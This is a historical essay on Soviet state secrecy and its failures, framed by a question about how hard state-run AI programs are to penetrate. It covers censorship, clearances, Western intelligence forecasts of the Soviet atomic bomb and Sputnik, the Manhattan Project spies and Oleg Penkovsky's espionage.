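# Leaks and defections from Soviet secret programs as evidence on authoritarian secrecy

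## What authoritarian secrecy is and how it can fail

Every government keeps military and diplomatic secrets. An authoritarian government, whose rulers answer to no free press or contested election, can go further because it also decides what its citizens may read, which foreigners they may meet and whether they may leave. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan*, a history that draws on the Soviet archives, counts the Soviet Union among the most secretive states of modern times. The Soviet Union still lost major secrets when officers of its own intelligence services offered their help to Western ones, other insiders fled with papers, and some copied files for years before anyone noticed.

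The claim at issue is that a state which watches its citizens, controls their travel and punishes disclosure with death keeps secrets better than a democracy does. Some people now apply it to artificial intelligence, and expect a state-run program in China to be harder to penetrate (that is, to get a human or technical source inside) than one in a democracy. A long list of Soviet leaks does not refute this comparison, because democracies leak too. Soviet sources inside the wartime American atomic project, for example, described the plutonium bomb to Moscow before the first one exploded in July 1945.

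Four intelligence services appear often in this history. The KGB was the Soviet state security service, which policed the country and spied abroad, and the GRU was Soviet military intelligence. Their main opponents were the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services.

### The Soviet apparatus

According to Harrison, Soviet secrecy rested on state ownership of almost the whole economy, censorship, the ruling party's conspiratorial habits, and a secret police with a presence in every workplace. State ownership mattered because whoever runs an activity can control the information it produces. Official statistics attributed 99 percent of national income in 1937 to the "socialist" sector, though Harrison thinks this figure is somewhat too high. Matters that would have been private business elsewhere were therefore state business, and most of that business was not made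 public. Between 1930 and 1941, the central government and its main economic committee published only 3,990 of the 32,415 decrees they issued.

The Soviet government founded its censorship office, Glavlit, in 1922. The tsarist empire had employed 46 censors in 1917, while a Soviet science journalist who defected to Britain in 1966 said Glavlit had a staff of 70,000 or more. The censors even removed their own office from print. Harrison searched a corpus of 600,000 Russian books and found that mentions of Glavlit almost disappear in 1931 and return only in the late 1980s. This is good evidence that the state could keep a subject from its own readers, but much weaker evidence that it could keep one from foreign intelligence services, which had other ways of learning things.

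Under the party's code of conspiracy, officials were supposed to learn only what their work required, a rule that intelligence services call compartmentation. Soviet officials applied it strictly to each other. In August 1948 the Finance Ministry, which was drawing up the national budget, asked the Interior Ministry how many prisoners and guards it had to pay for in the labor camps. The Interior Ministry refused to answer, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would see the figures.

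An ordinary engineer encountered secrecy through the First Department (called the Secret Department before 1965). *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) reconstructs its work from KGB orders and government instructions. The First Department registered, copied, handed out and stored every secret paper in an institute or plant, and employees could obtain one only from its staff. Because the rules forbade mixing secret files with open ones, even bakeries and dairies had such offices. Most of the staff were not KGB officers, but the KGB had a say in who headed the office. Defence plants also had a deputy director in charge of security, usually a KGB officer under civilian cover, who could run his own informers.

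Access to secret documents required a clearance. Form No. 1 gave access to documents "of special importance", Form No. 2 to top-secret ones and Form No. 3 to secret ones. For the two higher forms, applicants gave the personnel department an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. The First Department passed these to the KGB, which searched its records. Under the rules of 1972, the KGB could refuse former emigrants, people who kept in touch with relatives in capitalist countries, and anyone who had dealings with foreigners that their job did not require. Nobody was allowed to tell applicants that the KGB had refused them, so managers had to make up another reason. By the mid-1980s the KGB was checking up to 2.5 million people a year.

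Travel abroad required a further check by the KGB, which gave its opinion on each traveller to the party's travel commissions or, for private trips, to the Interior Ministry. From 1970 it had orders to limit the number of people with secrets who left. According to figures that Lezina found for Soviet Ukraine in 1986, the authorities refused exit to 421 people, 103 of them because they knew secrets. Of the 2,822 people who did go on business to capitalist and developing countries, 188 knew secrets and 413, or roughly one in seven, were KGB agents. Whole regions were closed to foreigners. A factory that wanted to receive a foreign visitor had to clear the visit and its program with the KGB five days ahead, and only employees on a KGB-approved list could work with the guest. From 1969 the KGB also opened all foreign mail from people who lived or worked around the most important nuclear and military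 sites.

The Soviet state also hid whole towns. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi 2021) describes how the "closed cities" that did weapons research were absent from maps and unknown to the general public. *Paradoxes of Population Accounting of Closed Cities in the USSR* reports that more than a million people lived in unmapped towns of this kind, including those at naval, missile and space bases. The census counted them as residents of other cities. From 1963, Soviet cartographers widely falsified coordinates on public maps.

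The law of treason backed all this. The Central Executive Committee of the USSR's *Counter-Revolution and High Treason* (1934), a decree that added to the criminal code, punished espionage, betrayal of military secrets or flight abroad with shooting, or with ten years' imprisonment if there were mitigating circumstances. If a serviceman fled, adult relatives who had known of the plan faced five to ten years in prison. Those who had known nothing but had lived with him or depended on him faced five years of exile in Siberia. The later article, in force from 1961, carried ten to fifteen years or death. *Article 56 of the UkrSSR Criminal Code*, a glossary entry by the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (KHPG), gives the Ukrainian text, which still covered flight abroad and refusal to return. In practice the authorities treated any attempt to leave and settle elsewhere as treason, according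 to *Sentenced for "Betraying the Motherland"* (1968) in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin.

Less of this effort went into catching spies than one might think. In Ukraine in 1986, the KGB's economic counterintelligence branch claimed to have stopped five attempts by employees to pass secrets to foreign services. It opened ten preliminary files on suspected espionage, three on the transfer of secret information, and 298 on anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. A KGB chief in Vilnius said in 1985 that 85 percent of the leads his industrial officers followed up concerned "ideological sabotage", which included church ties and Western records. Lezina concludes that the system had become a means of controlling the population at large. Five attempts in a year may mean that deterrence worked and hardly anyone tried, or equally that the KGB was looking elsewhere. We cannot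 tell which from the KGB's own statistics, because they leave out any spies it never noticed.

A KGB review in 1988 found that more than 70 percent of specialists with Form No. 1 and 2 security clearances never came into contact with a state secret. Harrison argues that beyond a certain point, more secrecy began to weaken the state's capacity.

### Four things a program can hide

A state can hide a program's existence, its progress, its technical content, and what its leaders intend to do with it. It can keep some of these secret even when others are exposed.

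A state can fail to hide that a secret facility exists. From 1927 the Soviet government moved its defence plants out of public view and gave them numbers for names. But newspapers kept reporting honors, and when the director of a numbered factory became a Hero of Socialist Labor, the British economist Julian Cooper could add the number to a register he built up over many years. He learned from such reports that the factory existed, though the press no longer published its location or what it made.

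A government can hide a secret program's progress long after the program's existence is widely known. American intelligence knew after World War II that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came years before the date CIA analysts had thought most likely.

The Soviet government deliberately revealed the existence of the MiG-25 interceptor by flying it at an air show in 1967, but its technical details stayed secret for another nine years. Western analysts overrated the aircraft until September 1976, when a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew one to Japan and American specialists took it apart.

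Intentions differ from other secrets because they need not be written down. The world learned that the Bolsheviks had killed Tsar Nicholas II in July 1918, but Harrison notes that no paper trail accounts for the decision. In those years the leaders did not trust their own files, so they left some decisions unwritten or destroyed the records. Once the files became more secure, they wrote down much more, including far greater crimes. Secure filing therefore had the side effect of producing documents that somebody could copy.

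### How a secret gets out

The KGB thought about secrets in terms of how they might get out. In 1966 its leadership told officers at defence plants to identify the data that an enemy could obtain "only with the help of agents", and to concentrate on that data.

An agent in place is a person who keeps his job inside an organization while secretly reporting to a foreign service. He is the most damaging kind of source, since he can go back for more and answer questions. Foreign services recruit some agents, while others, called walk-ins, volunteer. Vetting is supposed to keep out people with a motive to spy. Informers and surveillance are supposed to catch the attention of the authorities if such people get through, and the ban on contact with foreigners is supposed to leave them no way to hand anything over. Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, also includes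 placing one's own spies in the foreign service, where they may learn an agent's name. Soviet law also exempted a citizen recruited by a foreign service from punishment if he had done nothing for it and reported himself.

These controls were strictest for engineers and typists and looser for some of the people who knew most. The ban on meeting foreigners covered only contact outside official duties, so it left out diplomats and intelligence officers, whose jobs required such meetings. The 1987 clearance rules exempted senior party officials from checks altogether.

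A defector leaves the state he served and gives its adversary what he knows or carries. The state tries to prevent this with exit checks, closed borders, the treason law and pressure through his family. Lezina sees a principle of hostage-taking in the vetting of relatives. A defector's knowledge starts to go out of date the day he leaves. If he was already an agent of a foreign service, that service may bring him out in secret, which is called exfiltration.

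Documents can also get out while the people who keep them stay. To prevent this, clerks registered each secret paper to a named person at every stage from creation to destruction, so that a missing sheet could be traced to someone. The state also kept copying machines scarce. Vladimir Fridkin designed a Soviet photocopier in the early 1950s, and when colleagues began asking him to copy foreign articles, the KGB had the machine dismantled. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) argues that this culture of secrecy gave priority to controlling knowledge in its physical form. But a register reveals only missing papers, not those that someone has photographed or taken notes from. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) finds evidence of both obedience and evasion, and Ukrainian inspectors in 1986 recorded 762 breaches of the secrecy rules in 2,165 full inspections. Compartmentation limits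 what any one reader can take, but it is less effective against registry clerks and archivists, who handle everyone's papers.

Technical collection gathers secrets without a source inside the program, through satellites, intercepted signals, air samples and computer intrusion. False maps, closed districts and rules about communications were partly a defence against it. In 1986 the Ukrainian KGB reported 168 violations in the use of microwave relay links. Clearances and informers cannot protect against some methods, such as sampling the air for nuclear test debris that has drifted across a border.

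### How to judge a leak

One measure of a case is its disclosure lag, the time from the start of a secret activity to an adversary's first reliable knowledge of it. The lag should be considered separately for each kind of secret. For the MiG-25, reliable technical knowledge came nine years after the aircraft's public display, and longer after design began.

The volume and quality of leaked information matter separately. Thousands of pages on a minor subject may be worth less than one correct missile count, and an intelligence service has to be able to tell that the count is correct.

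How the source was caught is the most relevant fact for the claim about authoritarian states. If a colleague reported him or a surveillance team exposed him, domestic control worked. If a Soviet spy inside the CIA gave his name to Moscow, the arrest was a success for Soviet espionage and is little evidence of whether First Departments or mail opening worked. A source who was never caught is evidence against the controls, however strict they looked.

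The damage from a leak also depends on how the adversary uses the material. Intelligence that changes no decision does little harm to the state that lost it, and a service that acts on intelligence too openly may expose its source.

All four measures apply only to secrets that came out. Judging a whole group by its visible members is called survivorship bias, and here it causes two opposite errors. Known leaks make the Soviet system look worse at keeping secrets than it was, because the secrets it kept for good are missing from the list. The list of agents the KGB arrested leaves out those who were never caught, so it makes the system look better at catching agents than it was.

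## What the West missed about the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik

One partial check on survivorship bias is to look at Soviet secrets that foreign intelligence services badly wanted but did not get in time, such as the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, CIA analysts still called mid-1953 the most probable date. The agency's estimates from the years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, mostly show that it did not fail again, although much of the American press assumed it had when the satellite went into orbit on 4 October 1957.

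### The forecasts of the bomb

The American forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical office. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from October 1946 to the Soviet test. The first was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons programs, and its drafters warned that any such forecast was "at best educated guesswork".

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
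|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Steury points out that the analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. The test came about ten months before the earliest date they thought possible and nearly four years before mid-1953, the date they thought likely. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only a few months, which is true only if counted from the earliest date. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, notes that the committee's chairman read the mid-1953 date back to him.

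Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also predicted too late a date, though its forecast of a bomb by January 1951 was closer than the CIA's. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay on these predictions, the historian Gordin finds that scientists, generals and politicians all got the date wrong.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

ORE's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from clandestine sources. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the war began, and the Interior Ministry ran the weapons sites, which were deep inside the country. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

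Most of the information that got out came through Germans. After the war, the Soviet authorities took on German specialists, among them Nikolaus Riehl, whose firm had made uranium metal for the Third Reich. British intelligence reported his departure in June 1945, and by February 1946 American intelligence had located a German research group near Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Later that year a physicist named Adolf Krebs went to a job interview with Riehl at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow. He learned there that Riehl's team was producing uranium on an industrial scale. The Soviet authorities then let him go home to East Germany, and he promptly crossed into the western part of Berlin. After four more interviewees turned up in the West, the Interior Ministry tightened its controls, but the Germans' letters home still revealed where they were. Western services therefore knew within about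 a year that a large Soviet program existed, and they knew some of its sites and staff, but they could not tell from this information how far the work had progressed.

The analysts estimated Soviet progress from uranium supplies. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50 percent or more, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. Britain and the United States bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of ore would delay the Soviet program and used prewar geological surveys to estimate by how much. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

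Western analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld in East Germany reported on its output of distilled calcium, which was pure enough for extracting uranium from ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. In mid-1947 a source at the plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Riehl's factory. That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

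The passage that Steury quotes from the June 1947 report shows that ORE's analysts did consider this information, although Burr writes that ORE failed to. The analysts inferred correctly that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they then argued that the Soviet Union lacked the ore to run reactors on that scale, and concluded that the program must be going badly.

The analysts made a similar choice two years later. In a note attached to the estimate of 1 July 1949, a State Department official, Gordon Arneson, told his superiors that the Soviet Union seemed to have completed a chemical plant of the kind used to extract plutonium. He added that it might have built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. There was firmer evidence of a large program to make heavy water, which some reactors need. The analysts reckoned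 that if all the Soviet reactors used heavy water, there could be no bomb before mid-1951. The alternative was graphite, but there were not even "low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite. The analysts did not rule it out, and the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did come from a graphite reactor.

With so little direct evidence, the analysts had to fill in the rest from their own countries' history. Hillenkoetter told President Truman in CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that it was still necessary to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. That experience was misleading because the Americans had been first. Soviet engineers knew that a bomb would work, and they could read the Smyth Report, the official American history of the project, published in August 1945. They also had documents stolen by spies. ORE did not believe that espionage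 had helped the Soviet program at all. According to Steury, it still held this view in July 1950, months after Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the atomic spies, had confessed.

Soviet secrecy only partly explains why the West misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the practice of estimating from uranium ore supplies. The agency's Office of Reports and Estimates also seems to have paid the subject little attention, since none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The June 1947 report's worst case, in which the Soviet program kept pace with the American one from then on, put the first bomb in January 1950. By this rough calculation, a cautious reader of the leaked evidence might have been wrong by a few months. The analysts' trust in the ore figures stretched the error to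 years, but they relied on those figures because they had no source inside the program to correct them.

### How the test came out

The test stayed secret for less than a month, and the United States discovered it without a human source. In September 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had given the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was working routinely. On 3 September a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to trap radioactive dust, and technicians found traces of fission on them. This was the network's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had had natural causes. In a cautious report of 9 September, since published by Foreign Policy, Hillenkoetter told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific.

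More flights followed, including British ones north of Scotland, and the US Navy analysed rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Government and private laboratories worked on the samples independently and concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around its core, and that it had exploded between 27 and 30 August. A test a year or two earlier, before the network existed, might have gone unnoticed.

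On 23 September, Truman (1949) announced in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. According to a summary of the documents on History News Network, the Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans could detect one. They had wanted to keep the test quiet to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and they did not admit to it even after Truman's announcement. Their fear was justified, because the news helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 report in which American officials called for a massive increase in military spending. Truman did not explain how he knew about the test, but Burr notes that Soviet intelligence soon learned how from its spies at the British Embassy.

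### What Moscow knew about the American bomb

Soviet leaders had much better sources on the American program than the Americans had on the Soviet one. Stalin is said to have known about the Manhattan Project long before Truman did.

Fuchs was a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and soon began passing on British atomic research. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in a summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, credits him with the key information on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and main dimensions. In April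 1945, three months before the first American test, Moscow told its officers in New York that his latest material was very valuable.

Theodore Hall also volunteered. He was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and said that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. By May 1945 Soviet officers were forwarding his information on methods of separating uranium. Russell McNutt supplied designs of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May, who worked on the Canadian side of the project, handed over a tiny sample of enriched uranium. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer, gave away information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, and that his role stayed hidden for 70 years. In all, Soviet intelligence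 received about 10,000 pages of technical material.

American security officers had a scientist at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley discharged in 1944 for passing information, and they dismissed several suspects at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. But they missed Klaus Fuchs until 1949, when codebreakers reading old Soviet cables identified him.

Soviet designers copied the American implosion device for their first bomb. Two spies had separately supplied the design, which reassured them that American counterintelligence had not planted it. The stolen design also made Western control of uranium less of an obstacle, because poor ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor. A simpler uranium bomb would have required slower and more expensive isotope separation.

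Historians disagree somewhat about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. The Carnegie summary gives Holloway's estimate as "months or even years", and Burr, who also cites Holloway, says a year or two. Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions "about two years, according to some estimates". Two of these figures come from the same book, so they aren't independent. The figures also depend on guesses about how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved the problems alone, which nobody can check. Historians generally accept that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within some years without any spies.

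The United States and the Soviet Union guarded much the same secret in the same decade, and the Soviet Union guarded it far better. This is evidence for the claim that authoritarian states are harder to penetrate, and it still counts despite the later Soviet leaks.

Other differences between the two sides complicate this comparison, though. The Manhattan Project was also secret and compartmented, but it hired in haste while the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and it drew on scientific circles where communism had many admirers. Soviet intelligence had been recruiting abroad for decades, whereas the CIA was founded only in 1947. Some of the difference therefore comes from the skill and appeal of the spying side, and we cannot say how much would remain if the two services had been equally good.

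### Sputnik and the estimates before it

The Soviet government was far more open about its satellite than about its atomic bomb. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Moscow announced the same plan shortly afterwards. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, reconstructs how the agency interpreted the Soviet announcement.

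American intelligence correctly assessed when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American assessment, said the Soviet Union could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviet government spared no effort. The estimate of March 1957 said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

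The exact date was much harder to establish, partly because Soviet scientists gave conflicting hints. Leonid Sedov, the program's leading scientist, said in April 1956 that the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. In the summer of 1957 another scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come within months, and a CIA report of 17 July quoted a third as saying September or October. On 30 September the agency reported that a Soviet delegate to a conference in Washington had said the satellite was still being tested. Sputnik was launched on the last day of that conference.

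American intelligence knew even less about the rockets. Analysts first expected the launch from Kapustin Yar, a missile range they already knew. In the spring of 1957, photographs from U-2 spy planes showed activity at a second site, Tyuratam, but analysts could not tell whether the preparations were for a satellite or an intercontinental missile. On 26 August, the Soviet news agency announced that such a missile had flown. Congress asked the CIA whether this was true, and the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it.

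Ryan and Keeley think the CIA did not fail. They distinguish strategic warning, that an event is likely within a certain period, from tactical warning, which gives the day, and they credit the agency with the first. The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks* also concludes that the launch was not a strategic surprise. Ryan and Keeley's judgment calls for a little caution because they are CIA employees, but the wording of the two estimates supports it.

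Some of the CIA's later claims overstate what it knew before the launch. In its introduction to the declassified documents, the agency says that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. Yet on 5 July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that his analysts did not have enough evidence even to state a probability. Eloise Page, who worked on collecting scientific intelligence, recalled years later that her unit had the launch window, 20 September to 4 October, by May 1957, and that a colonel refused to circulate it because he did not believe anything the Soviets said in public. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave such a date.

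The CIA's own reviewers noted in 1958 that the agency had said the Soviet Union *could* launch a satellite in 1957, but "we had not predicted that the Soviets would". Herbert Scoville, who had run the scientific office, admitted in 1961 that it had guessed right without "really hard facts".

The people Sputnik surprised had not seen the estimates. Eisenhower, by now president, had seen them but had decided that being first did not matter much. In 1955 his administration chose the navy's Vanguard project, which was better suited to science, over an army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. CIA officials had warned repeatedly that the first satellite would bring great prestige. But the agency had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, and Eisenhower would not reassure the public by revealing what the U-2 flights had shown him about Soviet missiles. American secrecy therefore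 caused much of the shock of Sputnik and some of the later alarm over a "missile gap".

### Hiding progress and hiding existence

The Soviet state concealed how close the bomb and the satellite were to completion until the bomb exploded and the satellite began transmitting, events that outsiders could detect for themselves. The existence of the two programs was known earlier. The state tried to hide the bomb program, but the German specialists and their suppliers exposed it within about a year, and it made no attempt to hide the satellite program.

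The better forecast of Sputnik does not show that Soviet secrecy had weakened by 1957. The agency's review of the March 1957 estimate found that it rested more on educated guesses than on facts, much as ORE's drafters had said of theirs in 1946. The analysts had again judged Soviet progress partly by American progress. That method happened to work for satellites because the two countries were at about the same stage, as the CIA official Richard Bissell had observed in 1954. It had failed for the bomb because the Soviet Union was repeating work others had already done, with the help of documents whose theft the analysts knew little about. In both 1949 and 1957, outsiders could not tell from their evidence whether American progress was a good guide to Soviet progress.

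## Oleg Penkovsky's reporting, 1961 to 1962

The analysts who misjudged the Soviet bomb and guessed at Sputnik had no source inside either program. Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel with good access to Soviet missile documents, spied for the CIA and MI6 from April 1961 until the KGB arrested him in October 1962. Satellites did more than Penkovsky to close the "missile gap", an American overestimate of Soviet missile strength, though popular accounts give him the credit. Those accounts also credit him with helping to prevent a nuclear war over Cuba, where his contribution was mainly one missile manual.

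### Eight months of failed approaches

Penkovsky was a decorated artillery officer whose career had stalled. The GRU recalled him from Turkey in 1956 after he fell out with KGB colleagues there, and the KGB later discovered that his father had died fighting the Bolsheviks in the civil war. His patron, the artillery general Sergei Varentsov, found him a place at a Moscow academy that trained missile officers. CIA staff historian Randy Burkett writes in *The Courier*, the agency's essay on a film about the case, that Penkovsky used his eight months there to transcribe 1,500 pages of data on Soviet rockets. He hid them at his uncle's country house and meant to trade them for a new life in the West with his wife and daughter.

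The authorities would not post Penkovsky abroad with his family. But in November 1960 he moved to the state committee for science and technology. His job there was to look after Western delegations and get technical secrets out of them, so the rules against meeting foreigners hardly restricted him.

By then he had tried to reach the CIA. On 12 August 1960 he stopped two American students on a bridge in Moscow and asked them to take two envelopes to their embassy. One held information on the shooting down of two American military aircraft, including the U-2 flown by Gary Powers. The other held an offer to spy, descriptions of hiding places where the CIA could leave him messages, and a list of the GRU officers then in training with their future assignments. He also enclosed a photograph of himself with an American attaché he had met in Turkey.

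The American embassy was afraid of an incident and would not help the CIA answer Penkovsky. According to *The Spy Who Loved Us*, the agency then sent an inexperienced officer, code-named COMPASS, who telephoned Penkovsky an hour late, drunk, and babbled in broken Russian. Penkovsky kept trying through Western businessmen. In April 1961 he persuaded Greville Wynne, a British salesman who already reported to MI6 on his travels, to carry a package to the British Embassy. Wynne also reported that Penkovsky would soon visit London with a trade delegation, and the CIA and MI6 agreed to run him jointly. By then, Western caution and incompetence had delayed his spying for eight months.

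### Meetings abroad and handovers in Moscow

Penkovsky arrived in London on 20 April 1961, and the CIA and MI6 took rooms in his delegation's hotel. He had brought several pounds of copied documents and a long shopping list from his family and friends. Other officers did the shopping while he talked, which gave him an excuse for his absences. He spoke faster than four officers could take notes, so MI6 taped him, as CIA officer Joe Bulik recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive. The figures below come from Burkett.

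| Date | Place | What the West received |
|---|---|---|
| from 20 April 1961 | London | 17 meetings, 52 hours |
| 2 July 1961 | Moscow playground | 7 rolls of film (350 photographs), 2 typed pages |
| from late July 1961 | London | 14 meetings, 47 hours |
| September 1961 | Paris | about 12 meetings |
| October to December 1961 | Moscow apartment vestibules | brief handovers, no count given |
| 27 August 1962 | reception in Moscow | 600 pages of photographed documents, among other material |

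SPYSCAPE's article *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a total of 140 hours of debriefing and, reportedly, 10,000 documents and photographs. The second figure is imprecise because it counts documents and photographs together.

Penkovsky's main contact in Moscow was Janet Chisholm, whose husband Roderick headed the MI6 station there. Wynne brought Penkovsky photographs of her and her three children, along with a camera, 60 rolls of film and a candy box for passing the exposed rolls. The first handover took place at a playground near the Chisholms' apartment. From the autumn, she and Penkovsky met every other week, alternating between two places.

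Penkovsky borrowed many of the documents from the GRU's classified library. He requested each one from the librarian, signed for it, photographed it in a small office and returned it, so the register showed nothing wrong.

The KGB noticed some of Penkovsky's contacts. Its officers photographed Wynne going into the Chisholms' apartment, and they knew Roderick Chisholm was a spy. Burkett's explanation for their patience is that Penkovsky was supposed to have recruited Wynne as a source on Western industry. In September 1961 the authorities let Penkovsky travel to Paris even though the KGB had photographed him with Wynne only weeks earlier.

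By the summer of 1962 Penkovsky knew he was in danger. On 31 May he told Chisholm that he needed to defect soon. On 3 July he met Wynne in a hotel room he knew was bugged, turned on the radio and broke down. The KGB searched the room that night and photographed a shaving-cream can with a false bottom. Two days later Penkovsky spotted surveillance and told Wynne to leave Moscow. In August his new contact, the CIA officer Rodney Carlson, gave him a false internal passport, but the agency never seriously tried to exfiltrate the family.

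According to Burkett, the KGB poisoned Penkovsky on 7 September to get him into hospital and searched his apartment, where it found the camera and the passport. Burkett places the arrest soon afterwards, before the Cuban crisis broke. The usual date, which SPYSCAPE also gives, is 22 October, the day President Kennedy told the public about the missiles in Cuba. On 2 November the KGB used Penkovsky's signals to lure a CIA officer to a hiding place and seized the officer. Hungarian police arrested Wynne in Budapest the same day. A Moscow court tried Penkovsky and Wynne in May 1963. The Soviet authorities executed Penkovsky on 16 May and exchanged Wynne a year later for a Soviet spy held in Britain.

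### What IRONBARK contained

The CIA gave the code name IRONBARK to most of the documents Penkovsky photographed. In *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*, Parkinson explained to CIA colleagues in the early 1970s why he and other analysts were still reading them. The most revealing documents came from a top-secret version of *Military Thought*, the Soviet armed forces' journal. The CIA had not known about this version before Penkovsky. The Soviet high command set it up in early 1960 so that senior officers could argue frankly, and only army commanders and their superiors received it. Its contributors included the defense minister and his deputies.

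The generals disagreed about how nuclear weapons should change the rest of the army. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that any war in Europe would quickly become an all-out nuclear exchange, which left little need for millions of soldiers. He wanted to use the money saved on troops for the civilian economy. Three writers agreed with him. Many senior officers replied that nuclear strikes should support a land campaign but could not replace one. Most of those who discussed such a campaign thought Soviet forces could seize Western Europe in two or three weeks.

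Other articles dealt with weapons the Soviet Union did not yet have. Two articles in 1962 argued for destroying incoming missiles in outer space rather than waiting until they entered the atmosphere, and the first defence system around Moscow turned out to be designed that way. IRONBARK articles also said that the army needed mobile anti-aircraft missiles, which Western analysts first saw in 1964. But the documents were unclear about the purpose of ballistic-missile submarines, and Parkinson suspected that the subject was too sensitive even for this journal.

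These later confirmations are some evidence against the view that Moscow planted Penkovsky. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, found it suspicious that Penkovsky named no Soviet agents in the West and supplied some original documents. A CIA study completed in 1978 concluded that he was genuine. Moscow seems unlikely to have handed over accurate missile manuals and a correct preview of future weapons as part of a deception, although we can't rule out that the KGB learned of him early and let him continue.

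### Who closed the missile gap

After the Soviet Union announced its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) test in August 1957, American intelligence judged that the program had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the missile-gap controversy from that judgment. An official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals, recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that by the 1960 presidential campaign, press reports credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers while the United States had none. John Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, blamed the Eisenhower administration. In its talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA conceded that its estimates had contributed to the alarm but denied that they had caused it.

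The alarm suited Khrushchev because, according to Parkinson, his plan to rely on a small and cheap nuclear force depended partly on the Americans believing it was bigger. In this case Soviet secrecy hid a weakness for about four years. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies cut their figure for Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Their estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributed this "sharp downward revision" to "new information" and added that the same information strongly supported their count of medium-range missiles.

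Some of the new information came from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite program. Corona returned its first film about a week after Penkovsky stopped the two students in Moscow, and successful missions in the summer of 1961 photographed a number of Soviet sites. Penkovsky had supplied material on Soviet difficulties with ICBMs, but the military history website Weapons and Warfare reports that it had no immediate effect because it clashed with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure of him. The June estimate stayed cautious, although his first London debriefings were over by then.

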